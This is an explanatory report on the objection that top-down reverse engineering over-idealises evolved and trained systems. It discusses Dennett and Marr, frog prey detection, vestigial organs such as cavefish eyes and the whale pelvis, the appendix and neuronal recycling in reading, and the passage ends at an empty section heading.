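# Are evolved and learned systems optimised for what they appear to do? The over-idealisation objection to top-down reverse engineering

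## What top-down reverse engineering assumes, and the objection to it

Reverse engineering means working out how something works, and why its parts are as they are, without the plans. Engineers do it to competitors' products. Biologists do something similar with wings and kidneys, cognitive scientists with the mind, and computer scientists with artificial neural networks, whose inner workings nobody designed by hand. In top-down reverse engineering, the investigator starts from what the system is for, asks what design would do that job best, and then looks for that design in the system.

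Top-down reverse engineering rests on two assumptions. The function assumption is that the investigator knows what the system, or a part of it, is for. The optimality assumption is that the system performs that function as well as its constraints allow. Constraints are limits on the available designs, such as energy, materials or the starting point. Over-idealisation is the error of making both assumptions without testing them. The philosopher Daniel Dennett named the error, and the main statement of the objection is his essay *Cognitive Science as Reverse Engineering* (1994). Dennett had used the method for years and did not intend to give it up. Participants in a course discussion at the University of Southampton copied long passages of the essay into postings under its title, and Hunt (2001), Clark (2001), Cattell (2001) and Edvaldsson (2001) together preserve the argument.

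### Taking apart a rival's device

In Dennett's example, as transcribed by Hunt, Raytheon wants to compete with an electronic widget made by General Electric. Its engineers buy several of the widgets, run them, x-ray them and take them apart. They ask why the wires are so heavy, what the extra memory registers are for and, if this is a double layer of insulation, why anyone bothered with it. In asking, the engineers assume that such questions have answers, or as Dennett puts it, that "GE did nothing in vain".

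That assumption is sensible between two electronics firms, and the essay gives a reason. Five teams designing a wooden bridge to span a particular gorge and bear a particular load will produce similar designs, because the efficient ways of using wood are few and well known. The more constraints there are, and the better specified the task, the more of the design an outsider can predict from the task alone. Top-down reverse engineering runs this prediction backwards. The method should therefore weaken as the specification loosens, because if a hundred different bridges would do, knowing what a bridge is for does little to identify which one was built.

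The objection concerns only top-down method, in which an investigator goes from task to mechanism. Early on, Dennett sets aside another meaning of "top-down" in cognitive science, the influence of expectations on incoming signals in a model of perception. He gives the example of a speech-recognition program, hooked up to a chess game for a demonstration to Pentagon officials, that interpreted a general's throat-clearing as "Pawn to King-4". The program had too much top-down influence in its processing, whatever method its builders had followed.

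### Marr's three levels

The vision scientist David Marr gave top-down reverse engineering its best-known form. He thought it hopeless to build a theory of vision by modelling neurons, then groups of neurons, then brain regions, because the researcher would miss the overall picture. He proposed starting with the task instead, and distinguished three levels of analysis. The computational level covers what the system computes and why. The algorithmic level covers the procedure it follows and how it represents information. The implementation level covers the physical parts that carry out the procedure.

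Shagrir and Bechtel, in *Marr's Computational Level and Delineating Phenomena*, discuss an example from stereo vision. An object falls at slightly different positions in the images of the left and right eye, and the size of this difference, called disparity, is a clue to the object's distance. To use the clue, the visual system first has to match features across the two images. With four features in each image there are sixteen possible pairs, of which only four are correct. Marr and his colleague Tomaso Poggio proposed that the system computes a matching in which each feature has at most one partner and disparity varies smoothly almost everywhere. This describes what the system computes. Why the computation works depends on the world outside the head, where a point on a surface is in only one place at a time and matter mostly holds together in objects with smooth surfaces. In a world of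 spiky objects, the same computation would not produce correct matches, even if every neuron behaved as before.

The function assumption clearly enters at the computational level, where the researcher says that this machinery's function is to match features. It is less clear where optimality enters. On Shagrir and Bechtel's reading, the "why" has to show only that the computation is grounded in the world where the system operates, not that it is the best one possible, so a shortcut that fails under known conditions can still qualify. Dennett reads the tradition as more demanding. Cattell quotes his list of commitments that he ascribes to Marr, the AI pioneer Allen Newell and himself. One is the presupposition that one can specify the function of a cognitive system, and Dennett adds in brackets that this function "is to be optimally implemented".

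Researchers end up making the stronger assumption for a practical reason. Many algorithms can compute the same function, so a researcher who wants to infer the algorithm from the function without examining the mechanism needs a rule for choosing among them. The obvious rule is to choose the best algorithm that the hardware could run. Researchers therefore rely most on the optimality assumption where they have the least evidence about the mechanism.

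### The objection in two parts

Dennett credits the objection to the neuroscientist V. S. Ramachandran, who held that perception relies on a collection of shortcuts, and to others including the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter. According to the passage that Edvaldsson quotes, Marr's approach "over-idealizes the design problem" by assuming that an investigator can say what vision, or any other ability of the brain, is for, and that the machinery does this job as well as possible. Natural selection supports neither assumption, because nobody sets evolution a problem in advance and no selective force guarantees that the outcome is the best available.

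A defender of Marr could reply that everyone knows evolution doesn't work like an engineering department, and Dennett agrees. He attacks a subtler assumption, that the two processes, though different, produce the same sort of thing, so functional analysis should work equally well on the products of both. Whether that is true is an empirical question, and the answer could differ from one organ to the next.

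Reverse engineering originally meant extracting know-how from things people made, and Guest, Scharfenberg and van Rooij argue in *Modern Alchemy* that it cannot make sense of things nobody engineered. Dennett takes nearly the opposite view. He holds that biology is the reverse engineering of natural systems, and says one could cite thousands of successes. He also points out that people who take apart artefacts already allow for historical accidents and makeshift repairs, so the method does not require a flawless designer. The successes are hard to dispute, since nobody understands a heart without the idea that it pumps, but success in anatomy does not automatically carry over to brains, whose parts and functions are harder to see. Trained neural networks blur the line between engineered and non-engineered things, because engineers choose what the whole network is trained to do, but training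 determines its internal workings.

### Why Dennett keeps the assumption anyway

Dennett states the objection but keeps optimality as a starting point. He notes that engineers sometimes put pointless things into their designs, forget to remove parts that no longer do anything, or miss a shortcut that looks obvious afterwards. As a belief about real devices, the assumption is therefore "too strong", in the words Cattell quotes. But in the next sentence, which Clark quotes, Dennett insists that "optimality must be the default assumption", because reverse engineers cannot even begin unless they can assume a good rationale for the features they observe.

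These two statements are compatible if a default is a way of generating questions. Raytheon's engineers ask why the wires are so heavy because they assume the weight serves a purpose. They may find one (the wires carry more current than anyone had guessed), or they may find that General Electric had a surplus of heavy wire. Either way the assumption is useful, provided that the engineers are prepared to accept the surplus as an answer. Otherwise they could go on inventing purposes for ever. The biologists Stephen Jay Gould and Richard Lewontin made this complaint about explaining every trait as an adaptation.

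Clark disagrees with Dennett about where to begin. Some features of organisms have lost their use or never had one, and Clark argues that analysing design considerations is useless for these. A researcher who first examined how such a part operates would see that it does nothing needed, and would not have to search for a rationale. That seems right for a part that is idle. It is less helpful for a part whose effects are small or rare, because an observer who does not know what to look for can easily mistake it for an idle one.

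The function assumption can also serve as a default that later findings correct. Shagrir and Bechtel point out that scientists often revise their account of what a mechanism does while studying it. Research in biochemical genetics began as an attempt to explain how genes produce visible traits. That description of what genes do was wrong but good enough to start with, and in 1941 George Beadle and Edward Tatum recast the gene's role as producing enzymes.

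### Useful side effects

Dennett's further argument should worry a top-down investigator most, because it would hold even if evolution were a superb optimiser.

When human engineers combine two systems that work well alone, the systems often interfere with each other in unforeseen ways. Engineers guard against this by insulating the subsystems and giving each a single, well-defined function. Evolution has no foresight, so it takes no such precautions. It produces enormous numbers of poorly insulated designs, most of which fail because of their side effects. Occasionally, though, a side effect is useful, and selection can preserve it. The resulting system, according to the long passage that Hunt reproduces, contains elements "that have multiple functions". Dennett grants that some parts of anatomy are clearly separated, as the kidney is from the heart, and he doubts that anyone could reverse-engineer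 an organism without such separations. But he also sees functions superimposed on one another at every scale.

Dennett's example is memory. Models of the mind commonly separate a workspace for current thoughts from a long-term store that supplies it with material. An engineer would find that division natural, but Dennett saw nothing like it in the brain's anatomy. The evidence of the time, which he called crude, suggested that the same tissue of the cerebral cortex does both jobs, long-term storage through lasting changes in its connections and current thought through temporary ones. The two functions may share one space, but Dennett suggests that dividing the work into these two functions may itself be a mistake, and that the machinery may have "entirely different joints".

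If the brain does not have a separate "workspace" and "store", a researcher who starts with those two parts and looks for the best design of each will not find the brain's design, however well they optimise. Dennett's remedy was to search from the bottom up as well, as the Artificial Life movement did by specifying many small interacting elements and watching what they did together.

The wrong design may still work, which makes the error hard to notice. In *Reverse Engineering in Cognitive Science*, Miłkowski borrows the philosopher Jerry Fodor's distinction between weak and strong equivalence. A weakly equivalent model gives the same outputs as the original for the same inputs, while a strongly equivalent model also produces them by the same causal process. Only strongly equivalent models explain the original. A model with two memory components might reproduce everything that people remember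 and forget in an experiment and still be wrong about how the brain does it.

### Two meanings of "optimal"

Much of the dispute depends on what "optimal" means. Vilarroya (2001), in *"Two" Many Optimalities*, distinguishes two meanings that cognitive scientists tend to conflate. In engineering, a design is optimal if it meets its functional requirements as well as possible. In evolutionary biology, a trait is optimal if its benefits minus its costs maximise the organism's fitness, meaning its capacity to survive and reproduce. A trait can therefore meet its functional requirements poorly and still serve the organism's fitness well.

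Frogs, for example, catch flies by flicking out their tongues, but any small dark object triggers the flick, even a lead pellet. The mechanism is flawed if we describe it as a fly detector, but it may still be the best one available for the frog's fitness. Enough of the small dark objects where frogs evolved were edible, and circuitry that could distinguish flies from everything else would have taken more resources to build and run.

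Suppose that 100 small dark objects come within a frog's reach each day, and 90 of them are flies. Each fly provides 10 units of energy, and each strike at something else wastes 2. A loose detector responds to every small dark object and uses 50 units a day, while a strict one responds only to flies and uses 120. The frog catches every fly with either detector, but the loose one leaves it with 900 − 20 − 50 = 830 units and the strict one with 900 − 120 = 780. If energy stands in for fitness, selection favours the loose detector even though it makes mistakes.

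Other inputs, equally invented, reverse the result:

| Invented conditions | Loose detector, net units | Strict detector, net units |
|---|---|---|
| 90 flies, 10 other objects, 2 units lost per wrong strike | 830 | 780 |
| 60 flies, 40 other objects, 2 units lost per wrong strike | 470 | 480 |
| 90 flies, 10 other objects, 10 units lost per wrong strike | 750 | 780 |

Both detectors catch every fly, so the number of flies does not affect the comparison. The strict detector uses 70 more units of energy a day to run, so it yields more net energy only if the loose detector wastes more than 70 units a day on wrong strikes. At 2 units per wrong strike, that requires more than 35 inedible objects a day. Under the constraint that the frog can spare at most 100 units a day for the detector, the strict design is ruled out, and the loose one is the best available in every row. If the objective, the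 quantity to maximise, is the share of strikes that hit a fly instead of net energy, the strict detector is better in every row where it is available, with 100 per cent against 90 or 60. Calling the frog's detector "optimal" or "not optimal" is therefore meaningless until one has specified the objective and the constraints.

This also shows how easily the notion can become empty. Vilarroya has no measurements of what a fly-only detector would cost a frog, and says only that the extra cost "arguably" outweighs the gain in accuracy. Without measurements, anyone who sees a frog swallow a pellet can postulate a cost just large enough to make the swallowing optimal. The claim gains content only if the investigator establishes the costs independently, preferably before observing the animal's behaviour. Vilarroya concedes that this is difficult because the list of factors that determine where benefit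 most exceeds cost is open-ended.

The frog is also a problem for the function assumption. An observer who saw what the mechanism ordinarily does would infer that its function is to catch flies, but the mechanism is sensitive to small dark objects in general. Both descriptions fit the frog's behaviour equally well in a pond full of flies, and a test with something like a pellet is needed to distinguish them. Vilarroya thinks cognitive scientists are especially likely to confuse the two. A biologist can watch a wing being used, but cognitive scientists can't observe a mental mechanism in that way, so they start with a problem the organism must have had to solve and then imagine a mechanism that would solve it.

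### Trained networks, and a change of vocabulary

The same questions arise for artificial neural networks, where researchers can inspect every part. A network is a large calculation made up of simple units, usually arranged in layers. Each unit multiplies the numbers it receives by adjustable weights, adds up the results and passes on a number based on the sum. The numbers the units produce for a given input are called activations. During training, a program repeatedly runs the network on examples, computes the loss (a number measuring how far the outputs are from the desired ones) and adjusts the weights slightly to reduce it. Engineers choose the loss, the examples and the arrangement of the units, called the architecture, but nobody assigns jobs to individual units. To find out what a part contributes, researchers often use ablation, which means removing or silencing the part and seeing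 what changes.

For a trained network, the top-down investigator has a recorded objective, which evolution does not provide, but this helps less than it might seem. The loss is an objective for the whole network and doesn't specify what any particular part contributes. Training may also stop short of the lowest loss that the architecture permits. How a network reached its final state may matter for explaining its parts too, as the researcher Naomi Saphra has argued.

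In *Mother Nature versus the Walking Encyclopedia*, Dennett (1989) repeated Hofstadter's complaint that programs designed wholly from the top down use their machinery too efficiently to resemble anything in nature, and offered the small networks of the day as a contrast. In such a network, one unit might be active whenever the subject is dogs, so an observer would naturally label it the dog unit, while other units follow no recognisable category. Dennett reported that the network still recognises dogs almost as well when the dog unit is disabled, but stops working when the labelled units are kept and the "noisy" rest are disabled. He named no particular network or experiment, so this is better taken as an illustration than as a result, but it describes the kind of evidence that could show a plausible function to be the wrong one.

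Miłkowski finds three activities called "reverse engineering" in cognitive science: inferring function from structure, breaking a system into components, and rebuilding it in another medium to show understanding. Researchers in interpretability, the study of how trained networks work inside, often use the term to mean breaking a network into components first and only then trying to work out what each one does. This is nearly the reverse of Marr's order, so the shared term can mislead. A 1990 software engineering definition that Miłkowski quotes likewise covers identifying components and their relations, without mentioning function.

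The meaning of "top-down" also shifts. In interpretability, it can describe a search for a concept that the researcher chose in advance, such as honesty. The researcher runs the network on honest and dishonest statements and looks for a direction that distinguishes the two. A direction is a pattern across many activations that can be read, added or removed as a unit. The search does not need the optimality assumption, because it does not claim that the network handles honesty in the best possible way. It still relies on a modest form of the function assumption, because the network might not use the direction that separates the researcher's examples. Ablating the direction is one way to test whether the network uses it.

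In this report, top-down reverse engineering means starting from a presumed function and working towards a mechanism, whatever researchers call it.

Anyone who explains a frog, a brain or a network in this way needs to answer the same four questions. What evidence shows that the function is known, beyond its seeming obvious? Under which objective and constraints would the supposed optimum be optimal? How close does the system come to it when measured? And did the two assumptions lead the investigators to the mechanism, or keep them from seeing it?

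## Vestigial organs

A kiwi has wings but can't fly. An investigator who assumed the wings were for flying, and looked in them for the best design for flight, would be wrong about the kiwi, even though its ancestors did fly. Vestigial organs are the standard example against the function assumption because their form suggests a function they no longer serve.

*A critical survey of vestigial structures in the postcranial skeletons* (Senter and Moch, 2015) defines a vestigial structure as one that has lost a major ancestral function, usually shrinking drastically in the process. Such a structure can still be useful, although people often use "vestigial" to mean "useless". Horses, for example, have thin bones on either side of the main bone of the foot, remnants of bones that once supported side toes. The remnants still guide ligaments, anchor muscles and prop up the small bones above them. Some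 biologists reserve the word for parts that do nothing at all, but most follow Darwin, who allowed a vestigial part to keep some lesser function.

Because the definition concerns history, applying it requires comparing a species with its relatives. Senter and Moch counted a reduced bone as vestigial only if it was full-sized in three related groups, each more distant than the last. This comparison can show what a bone has lost, but not what it does now, which requires other evidence.

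### Gould and Lewontin's complaint

The best-known attack on assuming function in biology is Gould and Lewontin's *The Spandrels of San Marco and the Panglossian Paradigm* (1979). Gould and Lewontin use "spandrels" for the tapering triangular spaces between the rounded arches that support a dome. These spaces are an unavoidable by-product of resting a dome on arches. In St Mark's in Venice, artists filled them with mosaics that fit so well that a visitor might think the builders had made the spaces to hold the pictures.

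Gould and Lewontin thought biologists regularly made the visitor's mistake. A biologist would divide an organism into traits and explain each as the best design for some function. If a trait looked poorly designed, the biologist would call it a compromise that improved some other part. Gould and Lewontin agreed that natural selection was the most important mechanism of evolution. They objected that biologists accepted adaptive explanations just because they were plausible, and when one failed, replaced it with another adaptive explanation.

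One of their examples concerns bluebirds. David Barash placed a stuffed male near two nests, once before the females laid and twice afterwards. The returning males were most aggressive towards both the model and their own mates the first time. Barash reasoned that a rival threatens a male's paternity only before the eggs exist. But the males might have learned that the model was a dummy, and Barash did not try the obvious check of showing it to a male for the first time after laying. When Morton and colleagues repeated the experiment with a related species, the males never attacked their mates. Morton's team then suggested that replacement females were scarcer in the species they studied, which made both results consistent with evolutionary theory.

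*Tyrannosaurus* had short forelimbs, but its ancestors had longer, working ones. A museum label suggested that the animal used its forelimbs to get up from lying down. Gould and Lewontin were willing to believe that it used them for something, but a use for short arms doesn't explain why they became short. They suspected that the shrinkage was a side effect of growth patterns that enlarged the head and hind legs. Researchers could test this by measuring how the body parts scale together. An organ's apparent function, judged from what it does now, may therefore differ from its selected function, the effect for which natural selection favoured it, and there may be no selected function to find.

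They also retell an anecdote about pure top-down reverse engineering. Francis Galton was showing the philosopher Herbert Spencer his work on fingerprints and mentioned that researchers had dissected the fingers of unborn children to learn how the ridges arise. Spencer told him that this was the wrong way to begin, and that he should start from the purpose of the ridges and work backwards. The purpose, Spencer said, was obviously to shelter the mouths of the sweat glands between them. Galton replied that the glands open along the tops of the ridges. The anecdote is usually told to make fun of Spencer, but his hypothesis was at least specific enough to be refuted by looking at a finger. The bluebird story is worse because it survived a failed replication.

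### The adaptationist reply

Adaptationists, who expect most features of organisms to be products of selection for some function, have a strong answer and a modest one. Dawkins (2024) gives the strong answer in *Richard Dawkins on reverse engineering evolution's optimal beauty*, where he argues that selection cannot have perfected the outside of animals without also perfecting the inside, so the apparent mess inside a body must be as well designed as a running cheetah. His argument is based on what selection ought to do, so it needs to be checked organ by organ.

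Assuming that an organ has a function gives people a reason to look for it, which they lose if they dismiss the organ as a leftover. *The Function of the Cecum and Appendix* (1905) describes a lecture in which the surgeon William Macewen complained that his contemporaries called organs useless when they merely failed to understand them, and removed healthy ones while operating for other reasons. His own argument for optimism, that Nature was unlikely to have built the body so badly, was weak. But he was right that "useless" is also a hypothesis, and that a surgeon who acts on it needs evidence. This reasoning is close to Dennett's case for assuming optimality by default.

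### The eyes of cavefish

The Mexican tetra, *Astyanax mexicanus*, lives in surface rivers, where it has eyes, and in caves, where adults have only degenerate remnants of them. The two forms can interbreed, so researchers can trace the genetics of the loss. Asking what design would best suit a fish in permanent darkness is more useful than asking what the remnants are for, which would explain nothing. The answer would probably be a fish without eyes, because eyes use energy.

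Moran, Softley and Warrant (2015), in *The energetic cost of vision and the evolution of eyeless Mexican cavefish*, measured how much energy vision uses. In a sighted fish weighing 1 gram, the eyes and the optic tectum, the brain region that handles vision, used 15 per cent of resting metabolism, which is a lot for a young fish with little food. In a fish of 8.5 grams the share was 5 per cent, because eyes and brain make up less of a larger body.

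The way cavefish lose their eyes looks much less like good design. The eyes start to form in the embryo and then degenerate. Cells in the retina keep multiplying, but then die. In *Natural selection versus neutral mutation in the evolution of subterranean life*, Culver, Kowalko and Pipan (2023) therefore doubt that energy savings during development drove the loss, though nobody has measured those savings. The energy saved by not maintaining eyes later in life remains a plausible cause.

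Even so, a measured cost shows only that selection could have removed the eyes. Another possibility is neutral mutation. In the dark, a mutation that damages the eyes does no harm, so chance alone can spread it. For a single gene, Culver and colleagues give the probability that such mutations have taken over a population after *t* generations as

P = 1 − (4Nu + 1)e^(−ut)

where *N* is the effective size of the breeding population and *u* is the mutation rate per generation. Take *N* as 200 and *u* as 1 in 100,000, both values from their review. If cave and surface fish separated between 161,000 and 191,000 generations ago, as the most comprehensive analysis suggests, the probability is 80 to 85 per cent. If they separated only 20,000 years ago, as another study suggests, and produced one generation a year, it falls to about 17 per cent.

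Migration makes the neutral explanation harder to defend. Surface fish sometimes enter the caves and bring working versions of the genes. In a model that Culver and colleagues discuss, neutral mutation can predominate only if the immigration rate is lower than the mutation rate. In a population of 200, with the same mutation rate, that means fewer than one newcomer every 500 generations. Selection can overcome more migration than that, and an advantage of about 1 per cent for the gene versions that cause blindness could be enough.

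A third possibility is that selection favoured another trait and eye loss was a side effect. Cavefish swim towards vibrating objects, which helps them find food in the dark, and they detect the vibrations partly with sense organs in the skin over the empty eye socket. Yoshizawa, Yamamoto and colleagues (2012), in *Evolution of an adaptive behavior and its sensory receptors promotes eye regression*, crossed cave and surface fish and studied several hundred of their descendants. Fish with more of these organs in the socket tended to have smaller eyes (a correlation of −0.44), and two regions of the genome influenced the behaviour, the sense organs and eye size together. Making the eyes of surface fish degenerate produced neither the behaviour nor the extra organs, so eye loss alone does not cause them. Yoshizawa and colleagues concluded that selection for sensing vibrations had indirectly reduced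 the eyes. Their data do not show whether the same genes affect all three traits or whether separate, neighbouring genes are inherited together.

These explanations can all be partly true, and Culver and colleagues think selection and neutral mutation probably both contributed. They criticise most of the research for testing whether one process is feasible without testing it against the other. The remnant eye is a clear case against the function assumption, since it no longer sees and has no other known function. Researchers have measured how much energy eyes use, but they still haven't settled whether blindness is an optimum.

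### The detour of the laryngeal nerve

The recurrent laryngeal nerve works the muscles of the larynx, or voice box, so it is not a vestigial organ. Only its route is a leftover. The nerve runs from the brain down into the chest, loops under a large artery and climbs back up to the throat. According to *Neurological Complications in Thyroid Surgery*, the human nerve covers about 12 centimetres between the loop and the larynx on the left and 5 or 6 on the right. In large giraffes, the nerve is close to 5 metres long, according to an article from McGill University.

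An analyst who assumed good design would look for something useful that the nerve does on the way, such as sending branches to the gullet and the windpipe. But Wedel notes in the blog post *The pararecurrent nerve in dogs, and sometimes people too* that the route to those organs is just as roundabout.

Ancestry explains the route much better. *A monument of inefficiency* (Wedel, 2012) describes how the nerve appears in the embryo before the neck develops, and takes the same looping course in all living tetrapods, the four-limbed vertebrates and their descendants. As the heart and its arteries move down into the chest, they drag the nerve with them. The nerve loops round a different artery on each side, and the left artery lies lower, so the left nerve has further to climb. The loop is short in a frog, which has hardly any neck, and became absurdly long only as necks grew longer.

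Re-routing a nerve or blood vessel that takes a detour would mean changing an early step in the embryo's development. Dawkins conjectures that this disruption would do more harm than the better route would do good. If he is right, the detour is the best design available given how the embryo develops.

Human variation provides a partial test. In a surgical series described in *Non-Recurrent Laryngeal Nerve*, 17 of 3,098 nerves on the right went straight to the larynx, as did 2 of 2,846 on the left. On the right, this happens when the artery that normally holds the nerve down develops abnormally. *A Computed Tomography Study on the Prevalence of Lusorian Artery* describes the direct nerve as symptomless, so the larynx does not need the detour. However, the abnormal artery makes swallowing difficult for about 5 per cent of people who have it. An embryo can therefore produce the shorter route,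 but the change that produces it has some disadvantage, as Dawkins would expect. Nobody has compared that disadvantage with the disadvantage to a giraffe of several metres of unnecessary nerve.

The critics have the stronger argument in this case. An investigator can't infer from the nerve's function why it goes through the chest, and calling the route optimal adds a constraint whose effect nobody has measured.

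### The whale pelvis

Whales descend from four-legged land mammals that returned to the water roughly 54 million years ago. As they lost their hind legs, the pelvis shrank to a pair of small bones that no longer touch the spine and have no hip sockets. An analyst who assumed the pelvis was for supporting legs would call it useless, as biology textbooks have.

The bones do anchor muscles, including a pair that move the penis. Dines, Otárola-Castillo and colleagues (2014), in *Sexual selection targets cetacean pelvic bones*, asked whether competition over mating had shaped the bones. Nobody has good records of how most whales mate, so they used relative testis size as a proxy. Across many kinds of animals, males have larger testes for their size where females mate with several males, because the males' sperm compete. If the pelvis matters in mating, species with relatively large testes should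 also have relatively large pelvic bones.

They laser-scanned pelvic bones from 130 whales and dolphins of 29 species and measured each bone's size and shape from 962 points on its surface. For comparison, they also scanned the front pair of ribs, which have nothing to do with the genitals. Among males, after allowing for body length and how closely the species are related, relative pelvic bone size rose with relative testes size, with a correlation of 0.55, compared with 0.01 for ribs. In ten pairs of species, the more the two species differed in relative testes size, the more their pelvic bones differed in shape (a correlation of 0.82), but there was no such relationship for ribs.

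The rib comparison makes the study persuasive, since a general effect of body size or ancestry should have appeared in both bones. But the mating systems are inferred, and nobody measured whether a larger bone gives a male better control. A second statistical model, which allowed for missing bones and uneven samples, also found the link, but the link narrowly lost significance when Dines and colleagues restricted the model to animals with both bones. Female pelvic bones followed the same pattern as male ones. They may have their own function, because they anchor muscles attached to the clitoris, or they may simply share their development with the males' bones.

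The whale pelvis is therefore both vestigial and useful. Its use is not new, because the same muscles attach to the pelvis in all mammals. The ancestral pelvis had at least two functions, and whales lost the one that anatomists had treated as its purpose.

This supports the modest adaptationist reply, because a hypothesis about function led to a prediction that could have failed, and the data bore it out. But the hypothesis came from anatomy, as dissectors had been describing the muscle attachments since the nineteenth century. The function also explains only part of the structure, since someone designing an anchor for these muscles from scratch would have no reason to start with a hip.

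### The appendix

The human appendix is a narrow, closed tube attached to the caecum, the pouch at the beginning of the large intestine. In plant-eating mammals such as horses, the caecum is large and ferments tough food. Anatomists long regarded the human appendix as a useless evolutionary remnant.

Comparative studies by the anatomist Heather Smith and colleagues changed that view. *Correlation between the presence of a cecal appendix and reduced diarrhea severity* (Collard, Bardin and colleagues, 2023) summarises the research as showing that the appendix evolved independently several times among mammals, and that very few lineages that had one lost it. A useless remnant should usually tend to disappear and rarely evolve again. The repeated appearance suggests that the appendix gives some advantage but doesn't identify it, and the number of appearances depends on what anatomists count as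 an appendix.

There are two main proposals for what the human appendix does. One is that it shelters helpful bacteria. Because it is a dead end, the contents of the gut largely bypass it, so the bacteria inside could survive a bout of infectious diarrhoea and repopulate the colon. The other is that it helps to train the immune system. It is rich in immune tissue, and specialised cells in its lining pass material from the gut to the immune cells behind them. Both proposals could be true, so an analyst who assumed that each part has only one function might waste time choosing between them.

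Collard and colleagues looked for an effect of the appendix in the veterinary records of 1,251 primates at a French zoo, covering 20 years and 2,855 episodes of diarrhoea. They classed 13 per cent of the episodes as severe, meaning that the animal needed medication or died within two weeks. Species with an appendix had clearly fewer severe episodes, mainly early in life, when diarrhoea was most common. The difference in diarrhoea overall could have been due to chance.

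These results are less secure than one would expect from the number of animals. Every lemur and ape in the sample belonged to a species with an appendix, and every monkey belonged to a species without one. The comparison therefore rests on four broad lineages, and any other difference between monkeys and the lemurs and apes could produce the same result. Vets also decided which animals to treat, so if they treated some species more readily, the count of severe cases would change.

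Some studies found that people whose appendix had been removed had more recurrences of infection with *Clostridium difficile*, a bacterium that causes severe diarrhoea, and more serious *Salmonella* infections. Nobody has shown that the missing appendix was the cause. Still, these findings and the evidence from relatives both suggest that the appendix has a function, and it is now harder to defend the view that it is useless. The appendix is the adaptationists' best case of the four, though it supports the function assumption much more than the optimality assumption. Between 9 and 16 per cent of people get appendicitis at some point, and nobody has shown that a safer design was unavailable.

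### Telling a leftover from a working part

Comparing related species gives the best evidence of where a structure came from. If lineages in similar conditions keep the structure or evolve it again, that can be a first indication that selection maintains it. All but two of the 92 living whale species have kept their pelvic bones, and those two seem to have replaced them with sheets of cartilage that serve the same function.

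Given time and suitable mutations, selection should remove a useless part that takes a lot of resources to maintain, but one that takes few may persist indefinitely. Heavy resource use is therefore some evidence that a part is beneficial, but investigators can easily read too much into it. *Spooky Interaction at a Distance in Cave and Surface Dwelling Electric Fishes* describes cave fish that have lost their eyes but still generate electric fields, which can take up to a quarter of a fish's energy. The paper infers that the fish must have sufficient food and that saving energy probably did not drive the loss of their eyes. But even if food were scarce, a fish that finds its way by electricity might keep that sense and still benefit from the energy saved by losing its eyes.

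Variation between individuals can also help show whether selection maintains a trait. Gould and Lewontin report Adolf Seilacher's work on the zigzag patterns of clam shells, many of which are hidden under sediment or a thick outer layer. The patterns vary a great deal within most species, but much less in one species where they serve as camouflage, as one would expect if selection removes the animals whose patterns don't match.

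Removing or disabling a part is the most direct test of what it does now. When researchers detached the penis muscles of rats from the pelvis, the rats could no longer mate. This is stronger evidence for what those muscles do than any correlation between species. But the test can miss a function if it isn't done under conditions in which the part matters. A person without an appendix may notice no difference until they get a serious gut infection, and a surface fish without eyes would lose little in a dark tank.

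## Reading, done by brain tissue that evolved for something else

Brain tissue can gain a new function within one lifetime, whereas kiwis' wings and the eyes of cavefish lost their functions over many generations. People invented writing about 5,000 years ago, and until the last few hundred years most of them could not read, so there has not been enough time for a brain region for reading to evolve. Yet literate adults have one, and it lies in roughly the same place whatever language they read. Researchers call it the visual word form area, and it is on the underside of the left hemisphere, towards the back, among regions that respond to faces, objects and places.

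The area responds more strongly to words than to other images. Damage to it can leave people able to write but forced to read one letter at a time. *The reading brain* (Ghuman, Fiez and Boring, 2026) reviews more direct evidence from epilepsy patients with electrodes in their brains. Applying a current to the area disrupted patients' reading but not their ability to name objects or famous faces. Applying a current further forward and nearer the midline disrupted both reading and naming.

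An investigator who started by assuming that this region is for reading would have good evidence for it, because disrupting the region impairs reading. But natural selection cannot have favoured the region for reading, so its location and properties need another explanation.

### Neuronal recycling

The neuroscientists Stanislas Dehaene and Laurent Cohen call their explanation neuronal recycling. It is a hypothesis about repurposing, which means using an existing structure for a function other than the one that first shaped it.

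Before anyone could read, the human visual cortex, like that of other primates, recognised objects by combining simple features into more complex ones, even when an object's size, position or angle changed. Letters are small combinations of strokes that readers have to recognise in many sizes and positions, so the visual cortex already had much of the machinery needed for reading.

But according to Dehaene and Cohen, a new skill needs a "neuronal niche", meaning tissue that is plastic enough to change and whose existing function is "sufficiently close to the required function" (quoted in *A cultural side effect*). People inherit much the same layout of the visual cortex, so the niche for reading is in much the same place from person to person. Practice then tunes the tissue to letters and their combinations. The properties that practice does not change should affect how easily people learn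 to read and what mistakes they make.

Anderson (2010), in *Neural reuse*, describes what else should be true if reading uses brain tissue that evolved for something else. Readers of different scripts should use the same tissue, and they do, although the exact location varies. In one sample of 19 people that Ghuman and colleagues describe, no single point responded preferentially to written characters in more than about half of them. Other primates should have comparable tissue, and *The inferior temporal cortex is a potential cortical precursor of orthographic processing* identifies a candidate in monkeys with no training in recognising letters. Scripts should also resemble one another, because those that suited the visual cortex would have been easier to learn. Mark Changizi and colleagues found that letters average about three strokes across writing systems, and that the shapes strokes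 form where they meet, such as T and Y, occur with consistent frequencies.

The resemblance between scripts makes it harder to judge whether the region is optimal for reading. If people adapted their scripts to the brain, the region handles letters well partly because the scripts suit it. Someone who measured only its performance might therefore overrate its design. Similarly, the mosaics in St Mark's fit their spaces well because artists designed them to fit.

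### Telling b from d

A cup is the same cup whether its handle is on the left or the right. Few natural objects become something else when reversed, so a visual system that treats mirror images alike can recognise an object from a side it has never seen. The same property causes errors in reading. *The impact of learning to read on visual processing*, an editorial, notes that people originally process left-right mirror images such as b and d as equivalent.

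Suppose a child has just learned the sound that goes with b. The child's visual system treats the mirror image as the same thing, just as it would for a cup facing the other way, so the child gives the sound for b when shown d. To read correctly, the child has to unlearn this generalisation for letters, even though it remains useful for almost everything else.

An investigator who assumed that the tissue was designed for reading would not expect this error. A good letter recogniser would distinguish left from right from the start, so the investigator might look for something wrong with the child. If the tissue originally served object recognition, healthy beginners should be expected to make the error. Mixing up b and d is weak evidence by itself, since the two letters also sound alike. The case for recycling depends on the more general finding that people treat mirror images as equivalent,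 and on how learning to read affects this tendency.

Literacy seems to break the equivalence for letters and words, according to *Mirror-Image Equivalence and Interhemispheric Mirror-Image Reversal*. Brain scans of good readers show that the visual word form area automatically distinguishes words from their mirror images, but scans have not detected the same effect for pictures of objects. The equivalence thus largely persists where it is still useful, though *A cultural side effect* reports that learning to read interferes with processing the identity of familiar objects. This interference appears to be narrow. The editorial describes a large study by Santi and colleagues that found no effect of learning to read on children's performance in general tests of visual skills, and suggests that literacy may alter only the visual properties that interfere with reading.

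### Comparing people who can and cannot read

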